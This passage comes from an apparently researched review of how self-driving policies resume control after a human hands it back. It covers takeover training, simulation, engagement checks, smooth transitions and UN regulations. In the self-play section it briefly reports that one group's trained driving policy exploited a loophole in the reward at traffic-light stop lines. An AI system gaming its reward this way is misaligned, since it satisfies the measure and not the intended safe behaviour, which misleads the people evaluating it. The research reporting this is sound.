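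The researchers tested the new policy in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. It passed 81.6% of them, compared with 70.9% for the original policy and 75.3% for a policy trained to copy the recordings. The largest improvement was in left turns across oncoming traffic, where the pass rate rose from 42.6% to 72.3%.

### Avoiding a takeover or resuming after one

All three takeover methods mainly aim to produce policies that need fewer takeovers. In the roadworks example, the ideal policy would steer past the cones itself, so the driver would not need to take over. But that would not show that the policy can resume if the driver steers past the cones anyway and lets go half a metre off-centre.

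The training data overlap with what a handback requires. A recording of an expert just after a takeover shows how to continue from an awkward state, and TakeVLA's reconstructions let the policy practise doing so. Ren and colleagues also trained on human driving after the takeover, which may include states close to those in which drivers hand back control. But the policy itself drove the car into the takeover states, whereas a human may hand it back in quite different ones, with the policy's memory full of human driving.

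None of these studies tests the resumed segment separately. The expert's turns in TakeAD and TakeVLA last only 2 and 2.5 seconds, so the policy presumably regained control many times during data collection, but the published scores come from whole routes that the policy drove without the expert. A direct test would save the state at the end of each takeover, restart the old and new policies from it, and count failures over the next few seconds. Ren and colleagues' cars already save 30 seconds of data after a takeover. If they also saved the moment of handback and the 30 seconds after it, developers could run the same test on states that human drivers had left.

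These studies do provide some evidence about one kind of resumption, moving off after a stop. SimLingo normally relies on a rule that pushes the car forward if it has stood still for too long. Without this rule, 12.4% of routes timed out before TakeVLA's training and 9.2% afterwards. TakeAD's policy still needs a similar rule, which presses the accelerator for one second after 2.5 seconds at a standstill with no vehicle in front. Before takeover training, adding the rule cut timeouts from 28.8% to 14.3%. Some timeouts have causes other than a failure to restart, but the inertia problem clearly persists in recent models.

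### Practice in scenes rebuilt from real drives

Developers can also train policies in three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded streets, like those used in the navhard test. The usual technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs.

Lin and colleagues, whose extra modules greatly improved three planners, used such scenes to generate their training data. Every simulated drive began from a state recorded during human driving. The software rotated the planner's intended path by up to 10 degrees, warped it, added noise, and simulated the results. It kept the most promising drives and discarded those that strayed too far from the recording.

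One module learned to correct the planner's path, and another learned to predict how well a path would turn out. In use, the first proposed 20 paths and the second chose among them. Most of the improvement came from the second module. On streets outside the training data, UniAD completed 39% of its routes alone, 91% with the second module and 94% with both. Two other policies were trained on the same disturbed drives but did not choose among paths this way, and they completed less than 60%. The first module mattered more in ten scenes where another vehicle behaved aggressively, adding about 20 percentage points.

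Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, created displaced starts on a larger scale. They sent the simulated car along an alternative path for four seconds, which left it up to 2 m to the side of where the human had been, up to 20 m ahead or behind, and turned by up to 20 degrees. A programmed expert then drove for another four seconds. The researchers discarded any example in which the expert could not do so safely and legally, so every start they kept was controllable. They trained three kinds of planner on a mixture of real and simulated scenes.

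The table gives scores out of 100 on an earlier, smaller version of the navhard test, so they can't be compared with the navhard scores above.

| Planner | Overall | From displaced starts | Lane keeping from displaced starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 24.4 → 30.2 | 39.2 → 44.8 | 47.9 → 58.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 60.8 |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.9 → 48.0 | 58.5 → 65.4 | 56.0 → 57.8 |

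This is the most direct evidence that training can improve driving from displaced states. The gains are moderate, and all three planners still kept to their lane less well than the rule-based PDM-Closed, which scored 73.7. Latent TransFuser and DiffusionDrive returned to their lane more often but did not stay on the road more often. The training and test starts had the same 2 m limit and the same spacing, so the results show improvement within the range used in training but give little evidence about a car 3 m off its path.

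Tian and colleagues compared two experts. One brought the car back to where the human driver had gone, and the other, PDM-Closed, planned afresh from the displaced state. Every planner scored better overall after training on the fresh plans. However, Latent TransFuser did slightly better from displaced states after training on returns to the human's path (46.3 against 44.8). A handback may call for either response. The roadworks driver's car should return to the middle of its lane, but a car already most of the way past a lorry should usually finish overtaking.

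In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy first by imitation, then by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in risky, crowded scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The policy was penalised for hitting something or for moving or turning too far from the human's path. Occasional training on human driving kept its style close to a person's. In reconstructed scenes it had not practised in, its collision rate was about a third of that of policies trained by imitation.

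RAD's policy reaches awkward states through its own errors, so it can learn what leads to a crash and how to correct a small deviation. But a training run ends as soon as the car deviates too far, partly because the rendered images become unreliable there. The policy therefore never practises returning from beyond that limit, where a human who has just driven round an obstacle could easily leave the car.

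### Large-scale self-play

In self-play, crashes do no harm and the simulator doesn't need to produce realistic images, so policies can practise in far more states. Gigaflow, the best-known system of this kind, learned without human demonstrations. According to *SHRED*, a single policy controls its vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and extra inputs that vary between road users make them behave differently. Gigaflow's collision rate of 0.43% when starting from recorded Waymo states suggests that its feasible set covers nearly all the ordinary states that human drivers pass through, including many on unfamiliar roads.

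Sisask and colleagues built on Gigaflow's ideas but struggled to match its results. They trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on real roads. Their policies collided more often than Gigaflow's, ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The last fault is the most worrying for handbacks, because human drivers may not make room the way copies of the policy do.

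The starting states used in training also matter. States recorded from human driving resemble those after a handback, but most are calm. *SHRED* generates every starting state with a program, so it can include states missing from the recordings. It also makes vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists move differently from one another, whereas all of Gigaflow's road users follow the same equations of motion. *SPACeR* rewards the policy for behaving as a model of human driving would predict, which is meant to make the other road users more realistic.

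### How much can such training achieve?

The demonstrations may not be realistic enough to learn from. An invented correction may be physically impossible or depend on information that the policy lacks, and PDM-Lite's failed plans show that even a very good expert can produce bad demonstrations. Zhong and colleagues remove many bad corrections by simulating each one before using it. Another option is to replace demonstrations with scores. Tian and colleagues' GTRS-Dense planner did about as well when the simulated scenes supplied only scores for possible paths and no expert path to copy, but its results got worse without human demonstrations in the real scenes.

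Simulators also differ from roads. RoG-DAgger, TakeAD and TakeVLA all trained and tested their policies in CARLA, where the graphics and traffic behaviour are artificial. Reconstructed scenes look more realistic, but only near the recorded path, so they are least reliable for the large displacements that are hardest to resume from. Traffic in them may also just repeat its recorded movements. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, 120,000 scenes with traffic that reacted to the car were slightly more useful for training than 141,000 scenes without reactive traffic. Some evidence comes from real roads, as Ren and colleagues mention World Engine (2026), a system that generates dangerous encounters from fleet recordings, with reported improvements in road tests that did not test handbacks.

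New training can also damage skills the policy already has. TakeVLA worked best when a fifth of its examples came from takeovers and worst when all of them did. Zhong and colleagues used three new examples for every old one, and their policy scored slightly lower in Fail2Drive's familiar situations, so the right mixture seems to depend on the method. Training on displaced starts also raised the scores of Tian and colleagues' planners in ordinary scenes, but it made DiffusionDrive's successive plans much less consistent. Its consistency score fell from 73 to 32 when it was tested from displaced starts, which passengers might feel as jerky driving.

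A small loss of skill in ordinary driving can matter even if handbacks become safer. Suppose that new training for the policy in the earlier example halves its failure rate from awkward states, from 60% to 30%, but raises the rate from all other states from 0.1% to 0.4%. The overall failure rate after handbacks drops from 6.1% to about 3.4%, but in the original training conditions it rises from 0.4% to about 0.55%. Developers would have to measure both overall rates, because either alone would be misleading.

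No finite set of starts can cover every state. If engineers chose ten values each for the car's offset, angle and speed, and for the distance, speed and lane position of one other vehicle, they would have a million combinations. Policies can generalize to some extent, so they don't need to practise every one. In Fail2Drive, SimLingo often drove into a vehicle that blocked the whole road. After training with RoG-DAgger, it slowed and stopped, although its new training routes did not include this situation.

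A policy may not generalize in this way to the states that human drivers leave. Developers can make this more likely by recording those states and starting training runs most often from the kinds that are common or that the policy handles badly. They could also leave some kinds out of training, such as handbacks halfway through an overtake, and test the policy on them afterwards. If it fails from those states, it may also fail from others that nobody thought to include.

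## How can a system check that it is safe to accept control, and what do regulations require?

No training can prepare a policy for every state, so an automated driving system also has to detect states from which it should not start driving. Ideally, its engagement check would accept only states in the feasible set of the policy about to drive. Engineers can calculate this set exactly for a simple controller in a simplified model of a car, but they have to use rough limits or estimates for a neural network in traffic.

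### Calculating in advance which states to accept

*Smooth Transitions in Shared Control Using Constraint-Admissible Sets* (Kalabić and Di Cairano, 2019) describes a lane-keeping system that needs no button. The driver steers into a lane, and the system takes over once the car reaches a state from which the controller will stay within certain limits indefinitely. The driver takes back control by steering away. The design is for motorways and could suit both supervised systems and those that let the driver look away.

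At a constant 80 km/h, the limits were:

- The car is at most 0.5 m from the lane's centre.
- It moves sideways at no more than 0.5 m/s.
- The steering is within 5 degrees of straight and turns at no more than 10 degrees a second.

The state x consists of six numbers: the car's distance from the centre, its angle to the lane, the steering angle, and how fast each of these is changing. With the controller on, multiplying x by a fixed matrix A gives the state one step later. A second matrix, C, picks out the quantities that have limits. If Y contains the permitted values, a starting state x(0) is acceptable when

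Cx(t) is in Y for every t = 0, 1, 2, …, with x(t + 1) = Ax(t).

To find all such states, engineers start with those that satisfy the limits now. They remove the ones that would break a limit one step later, then two steps later, and so on. In the model, the controller always brings the car to the centre eventually, so after a finite number of steps no more states need to be removed. The remaining states are described by a list of inequalities, which the car's computer can check almost instantly without simulating the future. In effect, they are the controller's feasible set, with "safe" defined as staying within the limits.

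The roadworks driver's car shows why the prediction matters. At 80 km/h, half a metre left of centre and pointing one degree to the left, it drifts left at about 0.4 m/s. If the steering is nearly straight, the car satisfies every limit at that instant, but a moment later it exceeds the 0.5 m limit on distance from the centre. A check of the present state alone would accept the car, but the precomputed set excludes it.

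Kalabić and Di Cairano compared the two checks in a driving simulator with a gaming wheel that pushes back against the driver's hands. The driver changed lanes from the left, and the system took over near the centre of the new lane. When the system checked only the present state, the force in the wheel was typically twice as high as with the other check, and the transfer felt jerky. Presumably the system had taken over while the car's motion still needed a large correction. The comparison is based on the researchers' impressions during testing, and it concerns comfort more than the risk of a crash.

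The precomputed check is also stricter than safety requires. The roadworks car could easily straighten before it reached the lane line, yet the system would refuse to take over. The refusal does little harm if the driver is still steering and can centre the car.

The guarantee applies only to the model, which assumes constant speed, good grip and no force on the wheel from the driver. The model also leaves out other traffic, so the six numbers are the same whether the lane ahead is empty or a lorry is blocking it.

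The method can cover a half-finished manoeuvre if the system measures the car's state relative to a suitable path. When the driver steers towards the next lane while lane keeping is on, the software compares scores for returning to the centre and completing a lane change. It then checks whether the car's state is acceptable for the lane-change path. A car a metre from its lane's centre may be exactly where it should be on that path. In the simulator, smoothly turning the wheel about 20 degrees was enough for the system to take over the lane change. The design allows this only if lane keeping was already on, so a driver who starts a lane change in manual mode has to finish it.

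### Thresholds in open-source software

A neural network has no fixed matrix A from which to calculate such a set. Autoware instead compares the car's current state with the path and commands its software has planned. According to the documentation for Autoware's *operation_mode_transition_manager*, the default settings allow autonomous driving to start only when the vehicle is stationary. To allow it to start while the vehicle is moving, with a check, a developer must change two settings, one that permits such a start and one that turns on the thresholds. Changing only the first lets the system engage in any state, which the documentation marks as not recommended.

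The table lists the default limits in the Autoware documentation published by Tier IV, a company that develops the software. The example car is moving and both settings are on.

| Quantity | Limit for accepting control | Example car | Limit for completing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the planned path | 1.5 m | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Angle to the planned path | 0.524 rad (30°) | 10° | 0.262 rad (15°) |
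| Gap between commanded and actual speed | 10 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Commanded forward acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | none |
| Commanded sideways acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² (fails) | none |
| Gap between commanded and actual sideways acceleration | 0.5 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² | none |

The system refuses the example car only because the car would have to steer too hard. This steering threshold is a crude prediction and, unlike the limits on distance and angle, becomes stricter as speed increases. Following a curve of radius 49 m takes a sideways acceleration of 1.3 m/s² at 8 m/s but almost 13 m/s² at 25 m/s. Without the threshold, a car pointing almost 30 degrees away from its path could pass the check at motorway speed, even though it would leave most roads before it could straighten.

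The distance limit is loose. If the planned path follows the centre of a 3.5 m lane, a car 1.8 m wide and 1.2 m off the path is 35 cm over the line. If the driver straightened the car slightly and the commanded acceleration fell to 0.9 m/s², the car would pass the check with part of it still in the next lane.

The limit on speed difference is also loose, since the system could accept a car travelling 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster than planned. The change of control is complete only when the difference has fallen to 2 m/s and the other conditions in the last column have held for a tenth of a second. This must happen within ten seconds, so the car would have to slow by at least 0.7 m/s² on average. Otherwise the change fails and Autoware returns to the previous mode. A person who has just handed over control therefore needs to stay ready to drive until the software confirms the change.

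Autoware separately requires its diagnostics for the map, position, route, perception and control to be in order. The diagnostics can reveal a broken component, but none of the thresholds applies to the gap to another vehicle, tyre grip or how far the car is sliding. The planned path may allow for traffic that the software has detected, but a lorry that the tracker has not yet confirmed would not affect the path or the result of the check.

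The component that applies these thresholds is still part of Autoware 2.0.0, according to Autoware's */vehicle/status/control_mode* (2026), although the defaults may differ between versions and developers can adjust them for each vehicle. Autoware's */control/control_mode_request* (2026) gives no numbers but instructs developers to make the vehicle refuse any mode change it cannot make safely, such as when the new command differs greatly from the current one. For vehicles that bypass this interface, such as those with only a hardware switch, it advises changing modes when the difference is small, for instance at a standstill.

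Fixed thresholds have to suit every speed and road. The patent *Autonomous driving mode engagement*, by Wolff, Miller and Wu, proposes thresholds that adapt to the vehicle's current state. While a person drives, the system produces driving outputs in the background and compares them with these thresholds, then signals whether a transfer is possible. Such a check could accept a 10-degree angle at walking pace but reject it on a motorway.

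### Learning which states the policy can handle

Guan and Li's method estimates the feasible and recoverable sets with neural networks. It leaves the original driving policy unchanged and adds a recovery branch, which adjusts the policy's planned path when failure seems likely.

One network produces F, an estimate of whether the original policy will stay safe. To train it, the researchers ran the policy in simulation. If a drive ended without a collision or a departure from the road, they labelled all its states 1; otherwise, they labelled every state up to the failure 0. A second network produces G, an estimate of whether the recovery branch can bring the car back to a state the policy can handle. G is lower when the return takes longer or is less certain. The researchers trained the branch by reinforcement learning, rewarding each successful return.

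On the road, the system would work as follows:

1. The original policy drives alone until F falls below 0.3.
2. If G is at least 0.1 at that point, the recovery branch starts to correct the policy's path.
3. When F rises above 0.9, the corrections stop and the original policy drives alone again.

Guan and Li tested this on 1,708 nuPlan scenes, including many rare and dangerous ones. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which retrained the whole policy on the same unsafe scenes.

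| Outcome with the original policy | Safe with the recovery branch | Safe after retraining the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (244 scenes) | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe (1,464 scenes) | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |

The recovery branch did far less damage to the policy's existing skills. In scenes that were already safe, it was active only 1.2% of the time. But it made 13 of those scenes unsafe, and this matters more in ordinary driving, where dangerous scenes are much rarer than in the test. If the same rates applied everywhere, the branch would prevent more failures than it caused only where the original policy failed in more than about 1.8% of scenes. This figure isn't a forecast, because the branch might well cause new failures at a lower rate in calm traffic, but it is a reason to test there.

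One scene shows how far the estimates can be from the true feasible set. A car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle began to enter its path from the side. Under the original policy alone, the two collided. When the recovery branch was enabled, it intervened three times, for less than a second each time, and the car sped up enough to get past. After the first intervention, F rose above 0.9 and the original policy resumed. Yet when the researchers cancelled the second intervention, which had begun 1.5 seconds later, the car crashed. The state in which the original policy resumed was therefore outside its feasible set, despite the high F. An engagement check that accepted control whenever F exceeded 0.9 would have accepted it in that state too.

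F also covers only collisions and leaving the road. Speeding up towards a red light avoided a crash here, but the estimate does not account for the light.

Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. The proof assumes exact boundaries for these sets, but the real system has only the networks' estimates. Those estimates come from simulated drives of limited length, so a state labelled 1 may lead to a crash just after the simulation stopped. The network that produces F also takes its input from the original policy's processing of the scene, so if that processing misses a hazard, F may not reflect it either.

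The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, in which each action has one fixed result, but in traffic the same action can have different results. If the car can merge safely only when the van behind it slows, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is a correct label for the starting state. A system could instead estimate the probability of failure, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic.

Nobody has tested the method on handbacks, and its thresholds would need changes. When F is between 0.3 and 0.9, the system continues what it was already doing. Just after a handback it has nothing to continue, so a designer has to decide whether the recovery branch should be on or off at the start. If it is off, the original policy could begin driving alone with an F of 0.4.

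The limit on G, 0.1, is also very low. If recovery were certain, G would be about 0.99ⁿ for a return that takes n steps, so it would stay above 0.1 for up to 229 steps. But a value of 0.1 could also mean a quick recovery with only a one in ten chance of success. This limit is reasonable when the policy is already driving and about to crash, because even an unlikely recovery is worth trying. A system deciding whether to take over from a capable driver should require a much higher value. Like the robots' value estimates, F and G may also be least reliable in the unfamiliar states where a check matters most.

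### Avoiding a jerk at the switch

Even from an acceptable state, the system can start badly if its first command differs sharply from what the driver was doing. Many policies output a short path, which a simpler controller turns into steering and acceleration. Engineers can use that controller to prevent most sudden changes.

The usual approach is to start from the car's current steering angle and speed and move gradually towards the policy's commands. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, the component that passes commands to the vehicle, has separate limits for the period when control is changing. They cover acceleration, jerk, steering rate and the difference between the commanded and current steering angles. When control passes from a remote operator to the software, the turn indicators also keep their last setting until a new command arrives, so that they don't go out briefly during a lane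 change.

A gradual start delays the correction. Suppose the roadworks driver is still steering left, so the car is accelerating sideways towards the line at 1 m/s², and the system's target is 1 m/s² to the right. The car is 35 cm from the line and drifting towards it at 0.44 m/s. If the software lets the sideways acceleration change by 5 m/s² each second, the car stops drifting after 30 cm and stays in its lane. With a gentler limit of 2 m/s² each second, it crosses the line after about 0.6 seconds. Engineers therefore need to relax the limits when a correction is urgent.

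Controllers can also carry over an accumulated error. Many of them steer partly according to the present distance from the path and partly according to the sum of past distances:

steering = K_p × (present error) + K_i × (accumulated error).

The second term compensates for steady influences such as a crosswind. But if the controller runs in the background while a human drives, it counts the driver's chosen position as an error. A driver who stays half a metre off-centre for 20 seconds adds 10 metre-seconds to the accumulated error. If each metre-second turns the front wheels by 0.05 degrees, the total is half a degree, which in a typical car at 25 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s². The car would swerve at the handback and then overshoot the centre. Engineers prevent this by resetting the accumulated term, often to the value that makes the first steering command match the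 driver's.

A third problem is rapid switching. If a system accepted control at 0.5 m from the centre and gave it up at 0.51 m, small movements could switch it on and off repeatedly. Kalabić and Di Cairano therefore made the limits for leaving lane keeping twice as wide as those for entering it, at 1 m and 1 m/s. Guan and Li's values of 0.3 and 0.9 serve the same purpose. Whether the system will drive from a given state therefore depends on who is already driving. It would probably keep driving the roadworks car from its present position if it were already in control, but it would not accept the car there from a human.

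### Refusing, delaying, sharing control or stopping first

When a state fails the check, refusing control is usually the safest response if an alert driver is still steering. The main danger is mode confusion, because a driver who has already let go may not notice the refusal before the car reaches the lane line. A small dashboard symbol could easily be noticed too late, so a sound or a vibration in the wheel would be better. The driver should keep steering until the system confirms that it has control. This confirmation can lag behind the change because the vehicle takes time to report its new mode to the software.

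Delaying the handover may suit drivers better than refusing it. The system stores the request and takes over once the car reaches an acceptable state, much as Super Cruise does after a driver has steered by hand. The roadworks driver might need only a second or two to centre the car. But if the wait is long, the driver may forget the request or assume the system has already taken over. A delayed request should therefore expire, and the system should signal the start of automated driving as clearly as it would a refusal.

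Blending, in which the driver and the system both steer for a short time, can prevent a jerk and gives the system time to fill its memory with current observations. It works well only if both steer towards roughly the same path. If the driver steers left around debris that the system has not detected while the system steers right towards the lane's centre, averaging their steering may send the car into the debris. Blending also leaves it unclear for longer who is responsible. It seems best suited to cases where an attentive driver and the system could each drive safely alone and their steering differs only slightly.

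Stopping first, as Autoware does by default, avoids most problems with speed and timing. This is sensible in a depot or after a remote operator has moved a driverless vehicle to the roadside. On a motorway, stopping in a live lane could be far more dangerous than continuing half a metre off-centre, so a system should stop only if it can reach a safe place or has no better option.

### When the driver cannot continue

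If the driver has collapsed, refusing or delaying the handover leaves nobody in control. Blending the driver's inputs with the system's could treat the pressure of a body slumped against the wheel as steering. The check should therefore compare the risk of accepting control with the risk of not accepting it.

Suppose a policy fails from a certain state 5% of the time. The system should refuse control if an alert driver would fail only 0.1% of the time from there, but accept it if the driver is unconscious and the car would crash 80% of the time with nobody steering. The state, the policy and its failure rate are the same in both cases, so a single cut-off for F would give the wrong answer in one of them.

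The system also needs a different goal, which is to stop the car with as little danger as possible rather than continue the journey. It can do this from many more states, since a controller that can brake and hold its lane for ten seconds may be enough.

The hard part is knowing whether the driver is incapacitated. If the system waits too long, the car may leave the road, but if it acts too soon, it may take control from someone who has only bent down to pick up a phone. A warning gives an alert driver a chance to respond but delays the takeover.

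*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets time limits for how supervised systems respond when a driver looks away. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules used in many countries. Within five seconds, the system must tell the driver to watch the road, and within another three it must make the warning stronger. If the driver still does not respond, it must begin to bring the car to a safe stop at most ten seconds later. Up to 18 seconds can therefore pass before the car begins to stop, and at 25 m/s it travels 450 m in that time, which is tolerable because the system is already steering.

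A driver who collapses while steering by hand is in much more danger. An 18-second wait would be useless on a bend, and the regulation lets a system move from off to on only through a deliberate action by the driver. If the driver had switched the system on earlier and it was in stand-by, the rules seem to allow it to start assisting, warn the driver and then stop the car. Otherwise, a separate emergency function has to stop the car. UN Regulation No. 79 sets requirements for this kind of function, and manufacturers can have it approved on its own. It needs its own tests from poor starting states, because it has to start whenever the driver becomes unavailable.

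### What UN regulations require before activation

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, where the driver need not supervise but must take over on request. Regulation 171 covers systems that the driver must supervise throughout. Both set conditions the system must meet before it starts to control the car.

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
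| Driver | In the seat, belted and available to take over | In the seat and belted, with the system able to monitor attention |
| Equipment | No fault that affects safe operation, a successful self-check and a working data recorder | No detected fault that affects safe operation, and other required safety systems working |
| Road and conditions | A road without pedestrians or cyclists, with a physical barrier between directions, in conditions that allow operation | The system has not detected that it is outside the limits declared by the manufacturer |
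| Car's offset, angle or sideways speed | No specific limit | No specific limit, though a manufacturer may add one |

Neither list requires a check that the system can continue from the car's present state. Under Regulation 171, the protection depends largely on the limits that the manufacturer declares. The manufacturer could include a maximum offset and angle, as Kalabić and Di Cairano did, but does not have to. If the system cannot detect one of its declared limits, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe.

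Once the system is active, Regulation 157 requires it to handle every situation, including failures, and not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the system accepted the roadworks car and then hit a lorry in the next lane, the manufacturer could hardly defend it by saying that the driver had left the car off-centre. These duties give manufacturers a reason to check the car's state even though the activation conditions do not mention it.

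The regulation is more explicit about difficult states that the system itself creates. After an emergency swerve, the system must aim to return the car to stable motion and must keep operating once the emergency is over. A human who swerves and then hands back control may leave the car in a very similar state, but the activation conditions contain no matching requirement.

Both regulations set some rules for the switch itself. Under Regulation 157, a system that does not activate because it is unavailable must at least display this to the driver. It need not make a sound, which seems weak protection for a driver who has already let go of the wheel. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active assistance. It also limits the sideways jerk a system may cause while keeping its lane to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second.

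Under Regulation 171, if the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, speed control must resume by itself afterwards, as adaptive cruise control can after overtaking.

Neither set of activation conditions calls for a test from displaced states. Manufacturers demonstrate compliance with Regulation 157 through track tests, road tests and an audit of their approach to safety. The audit is especially important for conditions that the tests leave out. Regulation 171 combines physical tests, an audit and monitoring of cars in use. An authority could use an audit to ask what happens when a driver engages the system with the car off-centre or at an angle, but the activation conditions set no required range of starting states and no maximum failure rate.

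The global rules approved in June 2026 include UN Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems more broadly, including those in vehicles without a driver. UN News reported at the time that the rules would enter into force in about a month. But under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December.

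According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. UN News adds that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. Neither summary mentions activation conditions or tests that start from displaced states.

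Safety cases could deal with handbacks better than a fixed test, because the difficult states depend on the vehicle and where it operates. A depot vehicle that only starts from rest needs different evidence from a car that accepts control at 130 km/h. But authorities would have to ask for that evidence. For a car that accepts control on the move, a convincing safety case would specify the offsets, angles, speeds and traffic situations that the engagement check accepts, and report how often the system fails from each and how often the check wrongly accepts a state.
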